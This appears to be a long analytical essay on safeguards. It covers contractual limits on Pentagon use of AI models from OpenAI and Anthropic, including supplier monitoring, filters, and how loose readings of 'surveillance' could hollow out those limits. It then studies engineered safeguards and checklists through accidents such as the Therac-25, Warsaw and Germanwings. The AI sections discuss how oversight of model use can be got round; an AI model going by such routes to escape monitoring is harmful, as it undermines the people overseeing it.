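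OpenAI maintains that its agreement refers to fixed versions of laws and policies, so later changes to them cannot loosen it. The published wording supports this only in part. It cites Directive 3000.09 by date, 25 January 2023, but in a sentence about testing. The sentence on human control refers to law, regulation and Department policy without a date, and the years attached to the surveillance laws are part of their names. According to Zvi, nearly all the legal opinions on the question rejected OpenAI's claim, though he thinks the claim is arguable for the directive. The unpublished part of the agreement may settle the matter.

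This matters because Trump ordered the Pentagon in June to update Directive 3000.09. If the new version has looser testing rules, a static clause would still hold OpenAI's systems to the 2023 rules, while a dynamic clause would let the looser ones apply. The rules could also loosen without a rewrite, because Hegseth's January memorandum created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive non-statutory requirements, which would seem to include the directive's. Once the board has waived a requirement for human control, department policy arguably no longer "requires" it in that case.

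Reinterpretation is harder to guard against because the wording stays the same. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army whom Zvi quotes, tried to read OpenAI's amendment as a hostile Pentagon lawyer would. The amendment mentions the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, so he would give "surveillance" the narrow meaning it has there, roughly the interception of communications. Analysing location records the government has bought would then not count as surveillance. He would argue that "tracking" and "monitoring" imply following someone over time, so a single search for everyone in Tulsa who carried a certain phone near a certain street on a certain day would count as neither. Carson also thinks that, if officials apply the amendment in good faith, it restricts intelligence agencies more than current law, which lets them analyse bought data about Americans.

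Tillipman adds that "intentionally" might excuse surveillance that is a by-product of a broader task. Naming a prohibited use does not solve such problems by itself, because "domestic mass surveillance" has no standard meaning in American law either. The parties would need to define it, for example as any warrantless search of bought data that returns the identities or movements of Americans. An official could still break such a clause, but would find it much harder to claim compliance.

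Forbidding a particular use in the contract can also protect the supplier's filters. Zvi explains that both sides in the Anthropic talks cared so much about wording because they believed that a supplier bound by an "all lawful use" clause would not be entitled to build a model that refuses lawful requests, but could block a use the contract forbade. Zvi does not vouch for this legal theory. OpenAI says it keeps full control over its filters, but Tillipman considers it unresolved whether the filters or the lawful use would prevail if the two conflicted. She reads Hegseth's memorandum as a sign that the Pentagon would side with the lawful use.

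### Enforcing a limit against the US government

Even a supplier with a clear clause faces a customer with unusual powers. The government can usually end a contract whenever it wants, without alleging fault, through "termination for convenience", so it can replace a supplier whose limits it dislikes. In an ordinary federal contract, as Tillipman explains, a supplier in dispute with the government must typically keep working and claim relief afterwards. That relief is usually money, which does little for someone who objected to a particular airstrike or wiretap years earlier.

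Anthropic's 2025 agreement was an "other transaction", a flexible form of contract that the Pentagon uses for prototypes. The standard law on contract disputes does not apply to these agreements, so the supplier has only the remedies it negotiated. OpenAI has not disclosed the form of its agreement, but says it could terminate if the government broke the terms. Termination comes after the breach and withdraws the whole product, including uses that nobody objects to.

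The Pentagon can write much more enforceable clauses when it wants to restrain suppliers. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring 'Unbiased' AI* describes contract language the department issued in October 2026 to carry out Trump's order against "woke" AI. A supplier has 15 business days to answer a written notice that its model's outputs break the rules. Officials may demand documentation in advance, and the duties extend to subcontractors. Compliance is a material term, so the department has grounds to act if the supplier does not correct a violation. The public parts of the Pentagon's agreements with AI companies give the companies no comparable rights against it.

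Many suppliers have no contract with the final user. When the Pentagon uses Claude through Palantir's Maven system, Anthropic may have a contract with Palantir, and Palantir a separate one with the Pentagon. In general, only the parties to a contract can enforce it. If an officer misuses the model, Anthropic may have a claim only against Palantir, a valuable customer that may have done nothing wrong. A supplier can ask the prime contractor to include its limits in the contract with the Pentagon, but the prime contractor then has to sell the system with those limits.

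Secrecy makes the supplier less likely to learn of a breach. Anthropic's lawyer told a court in March that the company could not see how the military used its model and could not turn it off, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026). Zvi, however, describes Anthropic engineers who worked alongside the military and could monitor queries, though perhaps only in some places. A supplier that cannot see how its system is used has to ask, and asking can make the customer suspicious. Michael said that his concerns sharpened when an executive at an AI company, which he did not name, raised questions about whether the military had used its software in a successful operation. Press reports had linked Claude to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The Pentagon took the executive's questions as a warning that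 the supplier might interfere.

The government may also prevent a supplier from leaving. The Defense Production Act, which officials threatened to use against Anthropic, lets the president require companies to accept defence orders and put them ahead of other work. It is less clear that the president could use it to demand a product the company does not sell, such as a version of Claude without safeguards. But an order to keep supplying the existing product would be enough to prevent the company from ending the contract as a remedy. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that, if Anthropic told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready.

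The Pentagon pushed Anthropic out. Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth's two designations threatened its business with other government contractors. A federal court in California overturned one designation in August, and an appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that contractors who rely on Claude now face legal risk. Suing was not a reliable way to get compensation either. In an April order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the appeals court noted that Anthropic could not recover its financial losses even if it won, but declined to suspend the designation during a war.

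Other suppliers will have noticed this, and the threat of exclusion lowers *q* in the formula above, because a company that knows of a breach may decide that enforcing its rights isn't worth the risk. Trump went further in NSPM-11, telling the heads of national-security agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, including its ban on suppliers who can prevent a system's use. The order covers subcontractors and allows termination for default, which treats the supplier as the party that broke the agreement. Agencies may make exceptions for up to a year.

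### How Microsoft learned what its customer was doing

In its 2025 dispute with the Israeli military, Microsoft had a clear contract term and the power to enforce it but did not know of the breach. Its standard terms of service prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, a principle the company says it has applied for more than two decades. On 6 August 2025 The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to store recordings of phone calls obtained through mass surveillance of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Dawn's *Microsoft disables services to Israel defense unit after review* (2025) reports that the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew outlet Local Call also worked on the investigation.

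Microsoft opened a review nine days later. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, its president, Brad Smith, told employees on 25 September that the company had not looked at the customer's files, because it promises customers privacy. The reviewers used Microsoft's own records, including accounts, internal documents and emails. These supported "elements" of the reporting by showing how much Azure storage the Israeli defence ministry was using in the Netherlands and that it was using AI services. The evidence was less direct than press summaries implied. For example, SC Media's *Microsoft cuts services to Israeli military unit* reported that the review had confirmed mass surveillance.

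Smith said that Microsoft had disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services, but would continue its cybersecurity work for Israel. Microsoft could do this because it ran the servers, but it acted 50 days after The Guardian published its report. Within days of the report, Unit 8200, the signals-intelligence agency, appeared to have moved the data out of the Netherlands, and sources said it planned to transfer the data to Amazon's cloud, according to extracts from the newspaper published by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to The Guardian's request for comment. If the move succeeded, the unit lost Microsoft as a supplier of those services and some time.

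Smith thanked The Guardian and acknowledged that its sources had information Microsoft could not obtain because of its privacy commitments. Microsoft had promised the same customer both to forbid mass surveillance and not to look at its data. Keeping the second promise made the first very hard to enforce. Billing records can show that a customer stores an unusual amount of data, but not whether the data includes intercepted calls.

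Outsiders would have more trouble filling that gap on a classified American network, where sources who describe a misuse to a journalist risk prison. OpenAI plans to run its own monitoring and place cleared engineers with the Pentagon, which could let it learn more than Microsoft knew. But the engineers could report what they saw only to people with the right clearance, so the public pressure that led Microsoft to act might never build up.

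### Is procurement the right place for such limits?

Michael objects to contractual limits partly on safety grounds. If an operator violated the terms of service, he said, a model could "just stop in the middle of an operation", and soldiers might die. He also objects on democratic grounds, arguing that Congress makes the rules for the armed forces and refusing to let a company add its own policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, similarly told his staff, "You do not get to make operational decisions."

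The safety argument is strongest against a supplier that can cut off a system without warning. A contract can address this by requiring notice and a transition period, or by letting the supplier refuse new work but not interrupt a mission under way. Zvi writes that Anthropic was willing to help with a wind-down. In reply to the democratic argument, he says that such restrictions are ordinary in defence contracts, and that a company may decide what to do with its own property while the Pentagon buys elsewhere. The California judge, in a passage quoted by MeriTalk, agreed that the department is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice".

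That answer works less well when the buyer has no other supplier. In February 2026 Claude was the only such model in use on the Pentagon's classified networks, so a limit in Anthropic's contract was close to a rule for the whole department. Three months later the Pentagon had agreements with eight other companies. Some, including Nvidia and Reflection, develop open models, which the buyer can inspect and modify. Once the buyer has a copy, the supplier has little left to withdraw.

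Tillipman also objects to making policy through procurement, but her reason is that contracts are too weak. They bind only the parties that sign them, and the government interprets the legal standards they cite. OpenAI rewrote an important term within days because of a public backlash, and its chief executive announced the new wording on social media. She adds that the administration is removing much of the standard procurement rulebook, which leaves more to what each company can negotiate. The administration is also trying to limit what companies can negotiate outside defence. The General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, has drafted a clause that would stop AI systems from refusing requests because of a supplier's own policies. Tillipman wants Congress and the courts to settle these questions.

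Her argument is persuasive on surveillance, where a limit protects Americans only if it covers every tool the government uses. An analyst who may not search bought location data with OpenAI's model could run the same search on a model from a supplier whose contract limits the government only to "lawful operational use". The search would be legal with either model, and by using the second the government would keep both contracts.

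## Do engineered safeguards work better than rules?

An analyst can still run a search that a contract forbids. Engineers would rather remove the ability, which is why the hierarchy of controls ranks engineered safeguards above instructions. Several well-known disasters support that ranking. But an engineered safeguard responds only to what its designers chose to measure, and people have also died because a safeguard worked exactly as designed.

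### A radiotherapy machine without its interlocks

The Therac-25 was a Canadian machine that treated cancer with radiation. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, although hospitals had only eleven of the machines. The Therac-25 could treat shallow tumours with a beam of electrons, or deep ones with X-rays, which it made by firing a far stronger electron beam at a metal target. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path, and the worst danger was that the stronger beam would fire without the target in place.

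The Therac-20 radiation therapy machine had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to guard against radiation overdoses. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), decided not to duplicate all of them on the Therac-25 and relied more on software, which one programmer had written over several years. AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded software errors, yet it put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion.

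In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons, then moved the cursor up and corrected the entry quickly, as she had done many times. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and during that time the software missed changes to the beam settings. A different part of the program registered her correction and moved the turntable to the electron position, so the patient received a beam set for X-rays with no target in front of it. The console displayed "Malfunction 54" and a dose lower than prescribed, because the beam had overwhelmed the detectors. The machine often paused for trivial reasons, so she pressed "P" to proceed, and it fired again. The patient had been prescribed 180 rads, but simulations later suggested that he had received between 16,500 and 25,000. He died five months after the treatment. The same fault killed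 a second patient in Tyler that spring.

The Therac-20 had the same software error as the Therac-25. At a radiotherapy school in Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger noticed that fuses blew, sometimes three times a week, whenever new students started using the machine. He traced this to the odd ways they edited prescriptions. The Therac-20's protective circuits had kept the beam from turning on, so a bug that killed patients in Texas was "just a nuisance" in Chicago. This is close to a controlled comparison, since the two machines shared the faulty code but not the circuits.

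Comparing the Therac-25's software checks with hardware interlocks means comparing two engineered safeguards, because the software checks were also meant to block dangerous treatments whatever the operator did. They failed because they depended on the program they were supposed to guard. In January 1987, a bug gave a patient in Yakima, Washington, an estimated 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86. A one-byte counter returned to zero on every 256th pass through a routine, and the software skipped its check of the turntable whenever the counter was zero. The operator happened to press a button at one of those moments.

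AECL first responded to the Tyler deaths by telling hospitals to stop using the cursor-up key, remove the key cap and tape over the switch. Nine months later, at the time of the Yakima overdose, it had still not delivered the modifications it had promised. AECL's quality manager said that these modifications would have prevented the overdose. The US Food and Drug Administration concluded that software alone could not assure safe operation and asked AECL to recommend that hospitals stop routine treatment until the company had modified the machines. The final modifications included a circuit that cut off the beam after a single excessive pulse, whatever the software was doing.

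Belief in a safeguard can also delay the discovery that it has failed. After an overdose at Yakima in December 1985, the hospital's staff doubted that the Therac-25 was to blame because AECL had told them that new safety devices had reduced the hazard at least 100,000-fold. Three decades after the accidents, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups engineers still use.

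### Trains that stop themselves

On 12 September 2008 a Metrolink commuter train ran past a red signal at Chatsworth, near Los Angeles, and hit a freight train. The collision killed 25 people, including the commuter train's engineer, who had been sending text messages even though the rules prohibited it. Slides from the investigation, NTSB's *Collision of Metrolink Train 111 with Union Pacific Train LOF 65-12*, list the privacy of the locomotive cab as a safety issue because nobody could adequately monitor whether crews obeyed such rules.

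The NTSB (2010), the US board that investigates transport accidents, concluded that positive train control would have stopped the train before the signal. The system compares a train's position and speed with the signals and speed limits ahead, warns the engineer, and applies the brakes if the engineer does not respond in time. Although the board's conclusion is a judgement about what would have happened rather than a measurement, it is fairly safe because the system is partly designed to stop trains at red signals.

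The NTSB had pressed for such technology for decades, as Belfer Center's *The result of 50 years of NTSB investigations and advocacy* describes. Five weeks after Chatsworth, Congress required it by the end of 2015 on main lines that carry passengers or the most toxic cargoes. Detailed federal rules followed in January 2010, according to *NTSB*, a report on the crash in the trade magazine Safety+Health. The railways fell behind, and Congress extended the deadline, in some cases to the end of 2020. In the meantime, trains going far too fast derailed on curves that lacked working train control, killing eight people in Philadelphia in 2015 and three in DuPont, Washington, in 2017.

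The strongest argument against the mandate was its cost. The railways have spent more than $10 billion on the system, and the federal railway regulator estimated beforehand that it would cost about twenty times the value of its safety benefits. A rule against texting costs almost nothing, though it is much less reliable. Train control also does not protect people who walk onto the track or drive around a lowered barrier, and they make up most of the deaths on American railways.

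### A breath test before every drive

An alcohol interlock is a breath tester wired to a car's ignition that keeps the engine from starting if the driver has drunk too much. In the United States, interlocks are mainly used for people convicted of drunk driving, who would otherwise usually have their licences suspended. This allows an unusually direct comparison between a machine and a rule. A suspended driver may not drive at all, while a driver with an interlock may drive freely when sober.

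*Effectiveness of Ignition Interlocks for Preventing Alcohol-Impaired Driving and Alcohol-Related Crashes* (Elder, Voas and colleagues, 2011) reviewed 15 studies. In nine that compared drivers with and without interlocks, the median re-arrest rate for drivers with the device was a quarter of the other group's. After the interlocks were removed, it rose to 93% of the other group's. The devices had prevented drunk driving without changing people's wish to do it. The widely quoted figure from CDC's *Ignition Interlocks Reduce Alcohol-Impaired Driving* (2011) is a median fall of 67% in re-arrest rates.

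Drivers who accept an interlock may differ from those who refuse, and in some of the studies they were older or earned more. But one trial randomly assigned offenders to an interlock programme and found 64% fewer re-arrests while the devices were in the cars, even though only 64% of the group had one fitted. Afterwards the two groups had similar re-arrest rates. The rebound after removal also suggests that the device was responsible. *Do alcohol control policies work?*, however, judged the 2011 review to be at high risk of bias and called interlocks only "possibly beneficial".

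Re-arrests are also only an indirect measure of deaths and injuries, which matter more. First-time offenders with interlocks in Quebec had about 3.6 times the crash rate of those with suspended licences, and participants in California were 84% more likely to crash than the comparison group. The interlock users probably crashed more because they drove more, since the Californians crashed about as often as ordinary drivers in the state. Later studies of state laws, summarised in *Motor Vehicle Safety*, are more encouraging. States that required interlocks for everyone convicted of drunk driving had 15% fewer alcohol-related deaths, though they may also have done other things to discourage drunk driving.

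The biggest weakness of interlocks is that few offenders have them. Generally fewer than 10% of those eligible entered a programme, partly because many preferred a suspension they could ignore. Others said they had no car and then drove someone else's. If one offender in ten has an interlock and it cuts their re-arrests by 75%, re-arrests among all offenders fall by only 7.5%, assuming that all are equally likely to reoffend. Getting offenders to install the device took a credible legal threat. In one study, about two thirds chose the interlock when the alternative was electronically monitored home arrest.

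### Brakes that waited for the ground

Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320, landed at Warsaw in heavy rain on 14 September 1993. An airliner slows down on the runway using wheel brakes, spoilers (wing panels that reduce lift) and thrust reversers, which direct the engines' thrust forwards. Spoilers and reversers can be deadly if they deploy in the air. In 1991 a reverser deployed in flight on a Lauda Air Boeing 767, and the crash killed all 223 people on board. To prevent such accidents, Airbus had designed the A320 to keep both devices shut until its sensors indicated that it was on the ground.

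According to Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), the reversers would deploy only if both main landing gears carried enough weight to compress their shock absorbers, at least 6.3 tonnes each. The spoilers would deploy under the same condition, or if wheels on both sides were turning at more than 72 knots. The crew had flown the approach fast, as the manual advised after a warning of sudden wind changes. The right wheels touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. The left wheels touched down nine seconds and 755 metres later, and the spoilers and reversers deployed only then. The wheel brakes took about four more seconds to work. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment, and a pilot and a passenger died.

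The logic worked as designed. It used weight on the wheels and wheel speed to infer that the aircraft was on the ground, and a light, one-sided touchdown on a wet runway met neither condition. The high speed, strong tailwind and wet surface also lengthened the landing, so the delay was not the only reason the aircraft ran out of runway.

Loosening the condition would have made it more likely that the reversers could deploy in the air. Suppose each side's sensor fails to detect the ground on one landing in 1,000, wrongly detects it on one flight in 1,000, and errs independently of the other. If the computer requires both sensors to agree, it wrongly blocks the reversers on about one landing in 500 and wrongly permits them in the air on one flight in a million. If it accepts either sensor, the two figures swap. Requiring both makes sense if deployment in the air is much more dangerous than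 late deployment on the runway. But pilots often touch down on one side first in a crosswind, so the weight sensors' failures on landing are partly predictable and not independent.

### A door that kept the captain out

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, airlines reinforced cockpit doors to keep hijackers out. A crew member outside could still get in if the pilots became incapacitated. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Q&A* (2015), an emergency code set off a 30-second alert in the cockpit, after which the door unlocked for five seconds. A pilot inside could refuse entry by moving a switch to "lock". Without this switch, hijackers could have got in by forcing a flight attendant to give them the code.

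On 24 March 2015 the captain of Germanwings flight 9525, also an A320, left the cockpit during the cruise. About half a minute later the co-pilot set the autopilot to descend from 38,000 feet to 100 feet, according to the French investigators' report, BEA's *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (2016). The recorder picked up the buzzer, knocking, and finally violent blows on the cockpit door. The aircraft hit a mountain ten minutes after the captain had left, killing all 150 people aboard. In 2013 the captain of a Mozambican airliner had similarly locked out his first officer and crashed the plane in Namibia, killing 33.

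The cockpit door let whoever was inside keep others out, on the assumption that the person inside could be trusted. The rule meant to keep unfit pilots out of the cockpit had already failed, because it depended on pilots reporting their own illness. The co-pilot had not reported his, although a doctor had recommended psychiatric hospital treatment two weeks earlier.

According to FlightGlobal, French investigators accepted that the door had contributed to the crash but did not recommend changing it, because they considered attacks from outside the greater risk. This judgement is defensible but hard to check, because nobody can count the hijackings that the doors prevented. Some airlines addressed the risk with a rule instead, requiring a cabin crew member to enter the cockpit whenever a pilot left it. Lufthansa, which owned Germanwings, had no such rule, according to Euronews (2015). European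 regulators recommended it within days of the crash but relaxed the advice the following year, and Lufthansa dropped the practice in 2017. A flight attendant can open the door from inside but may not be able to overpower a pilot, and the rule also gives one more person access to the cockpit.

### An interlock that Congress abolished

From the 1974 model year, the US government required new cars without automatic protection, such as airbags, to have an interlock that prevented the engine from starting until the people in the front had fastened their seat belts. Leon Robertson, who observed drivers on the road, found belt use of a little under 60% in cars with the interlock and a little under 30% in the previous year's models, which had only a buzzer and a light. But a dog or a bag of groceries on the passenger seat could also stop the car from starting. Many owners had the device disconnected,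 and Congress received many complaints.

In October 1974 Congress barred the regulator from requiring the seat-belt interlock, or any warning buzzer that lasted longer than eight seconds. A decade later New York became the first state to require adults to wear seat belts. National belt use was then about 14%, and it is now around 90%. Police enforcement, publicity and more comfortable belts also contributed to the increase. Still, belt laws eventually achieved more than the interlock, even though people could break them.

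How much a device annoys people depends on how often it is wrong and how many people have to use it. Americans make several hundred million car trips a day. If every car had an interlock that wrongly refused one start in 100,000, several thousand drivers would be stranded each day. At the same error rate, interlocks for 200,000 convicted drunk drivers would strand a handful a day, and few voters would side with them.

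### Where the safeguards differ

| Safeguard | What it detects | When this misses the danger or blocks a safe action | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 circuit added in 1987 | One pulse of radiation that is too strong | Rarely | Administrative staff, in AECL's first plan; not the operator |
| Positive train control | A train about to pass a red signal or exceed a speed limit | People and cars on the track | The crew, under special restrictions, if the equipment fails |
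| Alcohol interlock | Alcohol in the breath of the person who blows | Someone else blows, or the driver takes another car | Usually nobody in the car |
| A320 logic at Warsaw | Weight on both landing gears or, for the spoilers, wheel speed | A light landing on one side | Nobody in time |
| Cockpit door | A valid code, and whether the person inside refuses | The attacker is already inside | The person inside |
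| Seat-belt interlock, 1974 | Weight on a front seat with an unfastened belt | Groceries, dogs | Anyone willing to cut a wire |

The devices that worked best measured something very close to the danger. An excessive pulse of radiation is the harm itself, and a train heading past a red signal is almost certainly doing something wrong. The sensors at Warsaw measured an effect of being on the ground that could appear late. Software on the Boeing 737 MAX acted on a false reading from one sensor and caused much worse accidents in the air. A better sensor can narrow the gap between the measurement and the danger, but no sensor could have enabled the cockpit door to distinguish the pilot who meant harm from the other.

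An override helps only if the person who holds it can be trusted more than the device. On the Therac-25, the operator could dismiss a warning with one key, and had learned to do so because harmless pauses were frequent. Giving the reset to someone else made the safeguard harder to ignore. In the A320 accident at Warsaw, the pilots tried to brake as soon as the first wheels touched down, and a manual override would have let them use the spoilers and reversers sooner. But in the A320 accident in the Alps, a pilot used his override to keep rescuers out of the cockpit. The two accidents seem to call for opposite remedies, and designers have to decide how far to trust pilots before they know who will be flying.

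User acceptance matters most where users can remove the device or vote against it. Positive train control requires nothing of train crews while it is working, whereas the seat-belt interlock annoyed people by requiring an action on every trip, mainly for their own protection. But making a system more convenient can also make it less safe. AECL let Therac-25 operators skip re-entering a prescription after a mistake, which Leveson and Turner count among the features that made the machine easier to use and less safe.

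### Has anyone tested the hierarchy?

Researchers have tested many individual safeguards, but the ranking of engineered safeguards above rules is much harder to test. Each level of the hierarchy contains thousands of unlike measures, and a good checklist may well work better than a bad interlock. The best-known accidents are also a poor sample, because investigators study disasters but not the crashes that safeguards prevented.

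The most relevant evidence comes from reviews of research on workplace accidents. Johnny Dyreborg and colleagues (2022) examined about 100 studies and found that engineering controls were among the most effective measures, particularly those that workers do not have to choose to use. This is stronger evidence for ranking engineering above instruction than for the full five-level order.

Hospital research shows that the effects of engineered safeguards can vary widely. Parantainen and colleagues (2011) pooled randomised trials and found that surgeons who stitched with blunt needles had roughly half as many pierced gloves. Reddy and colleagues (2017) found weaker and less consistent evidence for needles with built-in guards, although both measures rank above training in the hierarchy.

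The evidence from road safety is similarly mixed. *Effects of interventions for preventing road traffic crashes*, an overview of earlier reviews, found that electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a car from skidding, reduced crashes, but it found no proven effect of alcohol interlocks on crashes. Stability control needs nothing from the driver and fits the ranking well. Interlocks are harder to rank because drivers usually have to bring the car in every 30 days so that staff can check the recorded data for failed starts and tampering. Elder and colleagues think this supervision may help to reduce re-arrests, so the inspections may account for part of the reduction attributed to the device.

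## What do checklists achieve, and when do they fail?

Alcohol interlocks come with regular inspections, but some procedures protect people without any device. The best-studied example is the checklist. It falls between a promise, such as a pilot saying she will set the flaps, and a technical constraint, such as an interlock that blocks the throttles until the flaps are out. A checklist is weaker than an interlock because the crew can ignore it and still take off. But it breaks a broad intention, such as preparing the aircraft for take-off, into small steps, and a colleague can see whether each one has been done.

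### From a locked tail to a spoken reply

On 30 October 1935 Boeing's Model 299, the prototype of the B-17 bomber, crashed just after take-off at Wright Field in Dayton, Ohio, and both pilots died. The crew had forgotten to release the gust lock, which stops the wind from moving the control surfaces of a parked aircraft. The Army's test pilot, Ployer Hill, had flown nearly 60 types of aircraft, so more experience was not an obvious remedy. Boeing and the Army introduced a written checklist instead.

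People often call this the origin of the checklist, but *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists* (Degani and Wiener, 1990) cites a US Air Service list from 1920 that included the advice "do not trust any altitude instrument". Engineers also dealt with the hazard directly, and many gust locks now block the throttle or the engine-start controls until the pilot removes the lock.

Most airlines use a type of checklist called challenge and response. The crew first set up the aircraft from memory. One pilot then reads out an item ("flaps"), both pilots look at the control, and the other pilot states its position ("fifteen"). A mistake in the set-up goes uncorrected only if both pilots miss it. Some military transport crews instead use a do-list, in which one pilot reads out each step and the other carries it out. This takes longer, and if an interruption makes the crew lose their place, they have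 no earlier set-up to rely on.

### Surgery

Most of the measured effects of checklists come from hospitals, because nobody has run a trial in which some airliners fly without them. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) tested a 19-item World Health Organization list in eight hospitals, from Seattle to rural Tanzania. Before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room, the surgical team confirms aloud items such as the patient's identity, the site of the operation and whether the patient has had antibiotics in the past hour. The researchers followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the list and 3,955 afterwards, and the death rate fell by almost half.

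David Urbach and colleagues (2014) looked for the same effect in 101 hospitals in Ontario, where the provincial government had required hospitals to report publicly on their use of the checklist. They compared about 109,000 operations in the three months before each hospital adopted it with about 106,000 in the three months after. The rates of death and complications hardly changed.

Neither study had a control group. Arvid Haugen and colleagues (2015) came closer to a proper trial. They introduced the checklist to surgical departments in two Norwegian hospitals in random order, so they could compare departments that had it with departments still waiting for it, across about 4,500 operations. Berry, Edmondson and colleagues (2017, *Proceedings from the 10th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination*) describe a twelve-part programme to help surgical teams in South Carolina adopt the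 list. Any hospital in the state could join. Alex Haynes and others compared the 14 hospitals that completed the programme with 44 that did not.

| Study | Deaths before and after | Complications before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues, eight hospitals | 1.5% to 0.8% | 11.0% to 7.0% |
| Urbach and colleagues, Ontario | 0.71% to 0.65% (could be chance) | 3.86% to 3.82% (could be chance) |
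| Haugen and colleagues, Norway | 1.6% to 1.0% (could be chance) | 19.9% to 11.5% |
| South Carolina, hospitals that completed the programme | 3.38% to 2.84% | Not measured |
| South Carolina, other hospitals | 3.50% to 3.71% (could be chance) | Not measured |

The Ontario result is consistent with the checklist saving some lives. Its margin of error allows for a fall of up to about a fifth in the odds of death, but excludes anything like the halving in the eight hospitals. Even the small fall that Urbach and colleagues measured would mean roughly 60 fewer deaths every three months, if it was real and the checklist caused it.

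Reviews of the wider research show similarly uneven results. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, published in 2016, covers 25 studies. In one study of 965 British orthopaedic operations, complications fell from 8.5% to 7.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. In another, of 6,935 American operations, wound infections after bowel surgery halved but deaths did not fall. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, a 2024 review of 13 studies, includes no randomised trial.

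### Catheters in Michigan and England

The other famous medical checklist is meant to prevent bloodstream infections from central lines, the tubes that doctors insert into large veins. Peter Pronovost and colleagues (2006) worked with intensive care units in Michigan on five practices, including washing hands, cleaning the skin with chlorhexidine and removing lines that patients no longer needed. Nurses could stop a doctor who skipped a step. The programme also included training, a cart that held all the equipment, and regular reports to each unit on its infections.

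The average infection rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of catheter use within 18 months. *Trends in the epidemiology of catheter-related bloodstream infections*, a Spanish study, reports a 66% fall across 103 units and a fall to zero infections. The zero was the median, so at least half of the units reported no infections in the period, while others still had some. Spain ran a similar programme in 192 units from 2009, and the risk of infection halved in 18 months.

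England's National Health Service tried to repeat the result between 2009 and 2011 in a programme called Matching Michigan. Infections in adult units fell by 60%, according to *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England*, although units varied considerably in how they detected and reported them. But Julian Bion and colleagues (2013), who evaluated the programme, found that the decline did not speed up after staff training. Infections that patients had caught before reaching intensive care fell in parallel, though a catheter checklist in the unit could not have prevented them.

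*Explaining Matching Michigan*, a study based on observations and staff interviews in the units, helps to explain this. It classes 11 of the 17 participating units it covers as "Low Impact". The main change in those units, and sometimes the only one, was a new system for collecting data. Staff already followed most of the recommended practices, even in two units outside the programme.

### Why the results differ

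Some of the difference may come from staff who ticked the boxes without doing the checks. Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in almost every operation, but Lucian Leape, a surgeon who studied patient safety, argued in an editorial published with the study that many teams had probably not actually used it. Even in the eight hospitals that Haynes and colleagues studied, staff took all six safety steps the researchers tracked for only 57% of patients, up from 34%. Poor use is a plausible explanation, but if every disappointing result is put down to it, no result could ever count as evidence against the checklist.

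General improvement in medical care probably accounts for much of the fall in England. It is a less likely explanation for the results in Norway, where some departments were using the list while others were not. In South Carolina, deaths did not fall in the hospitals outside the programme, but the hospitals that volunteered for its twelve parts and finished them probably had better managers.

The effect of a checklist also depends on how much room a hospital has to improve. Haynes and colleagues found that deaths fell from 2.1% to 1.0% in the four hospitals in poorer countries. In the four in richer countries they fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could be chance, and Ontario's rate started lower still. Surgical checklists seem to help most where staff often miss important steps and where someone trains them to use the list, while a legal duty to have one adds little by itself.

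### The crew that never started the list

On 16 August 1987 Northwest Airlines flight 255, an MD-82, took off from Detroit with its flaps and slats retracted. These wing panels provide extra lift at low speed, and without them the aircraft could barely climb. It hit a light pole and crashed, killing 154 people on board and two on the ground. According to the NTSB's *Northwest Airlines, Inc., McDonnell Douglas DC-9-82, N312RC* (1988), the crew never performed the taxi checklist, so they did not check the flaps.

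The crew had completed the previous checklist, for starting the engines, while leaving the gate, according to the FAA's *McDonnell Douglas DC-9*. Controllers then sent them to a shorter runway than they had planned for, and the first officer had to recalculate whether the aircraft was light enough to use it. The crew also missed a turn on the way. Other Northwest pilots testified that they usually finished the taxi checklist within a minute or two of starting to move. Degani and Wiener explain that by the time the interruptions were over, the aircraft had passed the places that normally reminded pilots to begin the checklist. The crew did not have to remember each item on it, but someone still had to remember to start it.

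The MD-82 also had an alarm that should have sounded when the pilots opened the throttles without setting the flaps, but it had no electrical power. Investigators traced the fault to a circuit breaker but could not tell whether someone had pulled it, it had tripped, or it had failed internally. They learned that some MD-80 pilots pulled that breaker because the alarm often sounded needlessly during taxiing. The alarm unit had a light to indicate internal faults, but the NTSB noted that it had not come on, so the crew had no sign that the alarm had lost power. Two safeguards protect people much better than one only if they are unlikely to fail together, and here neither failure was obvious from the cockpit.

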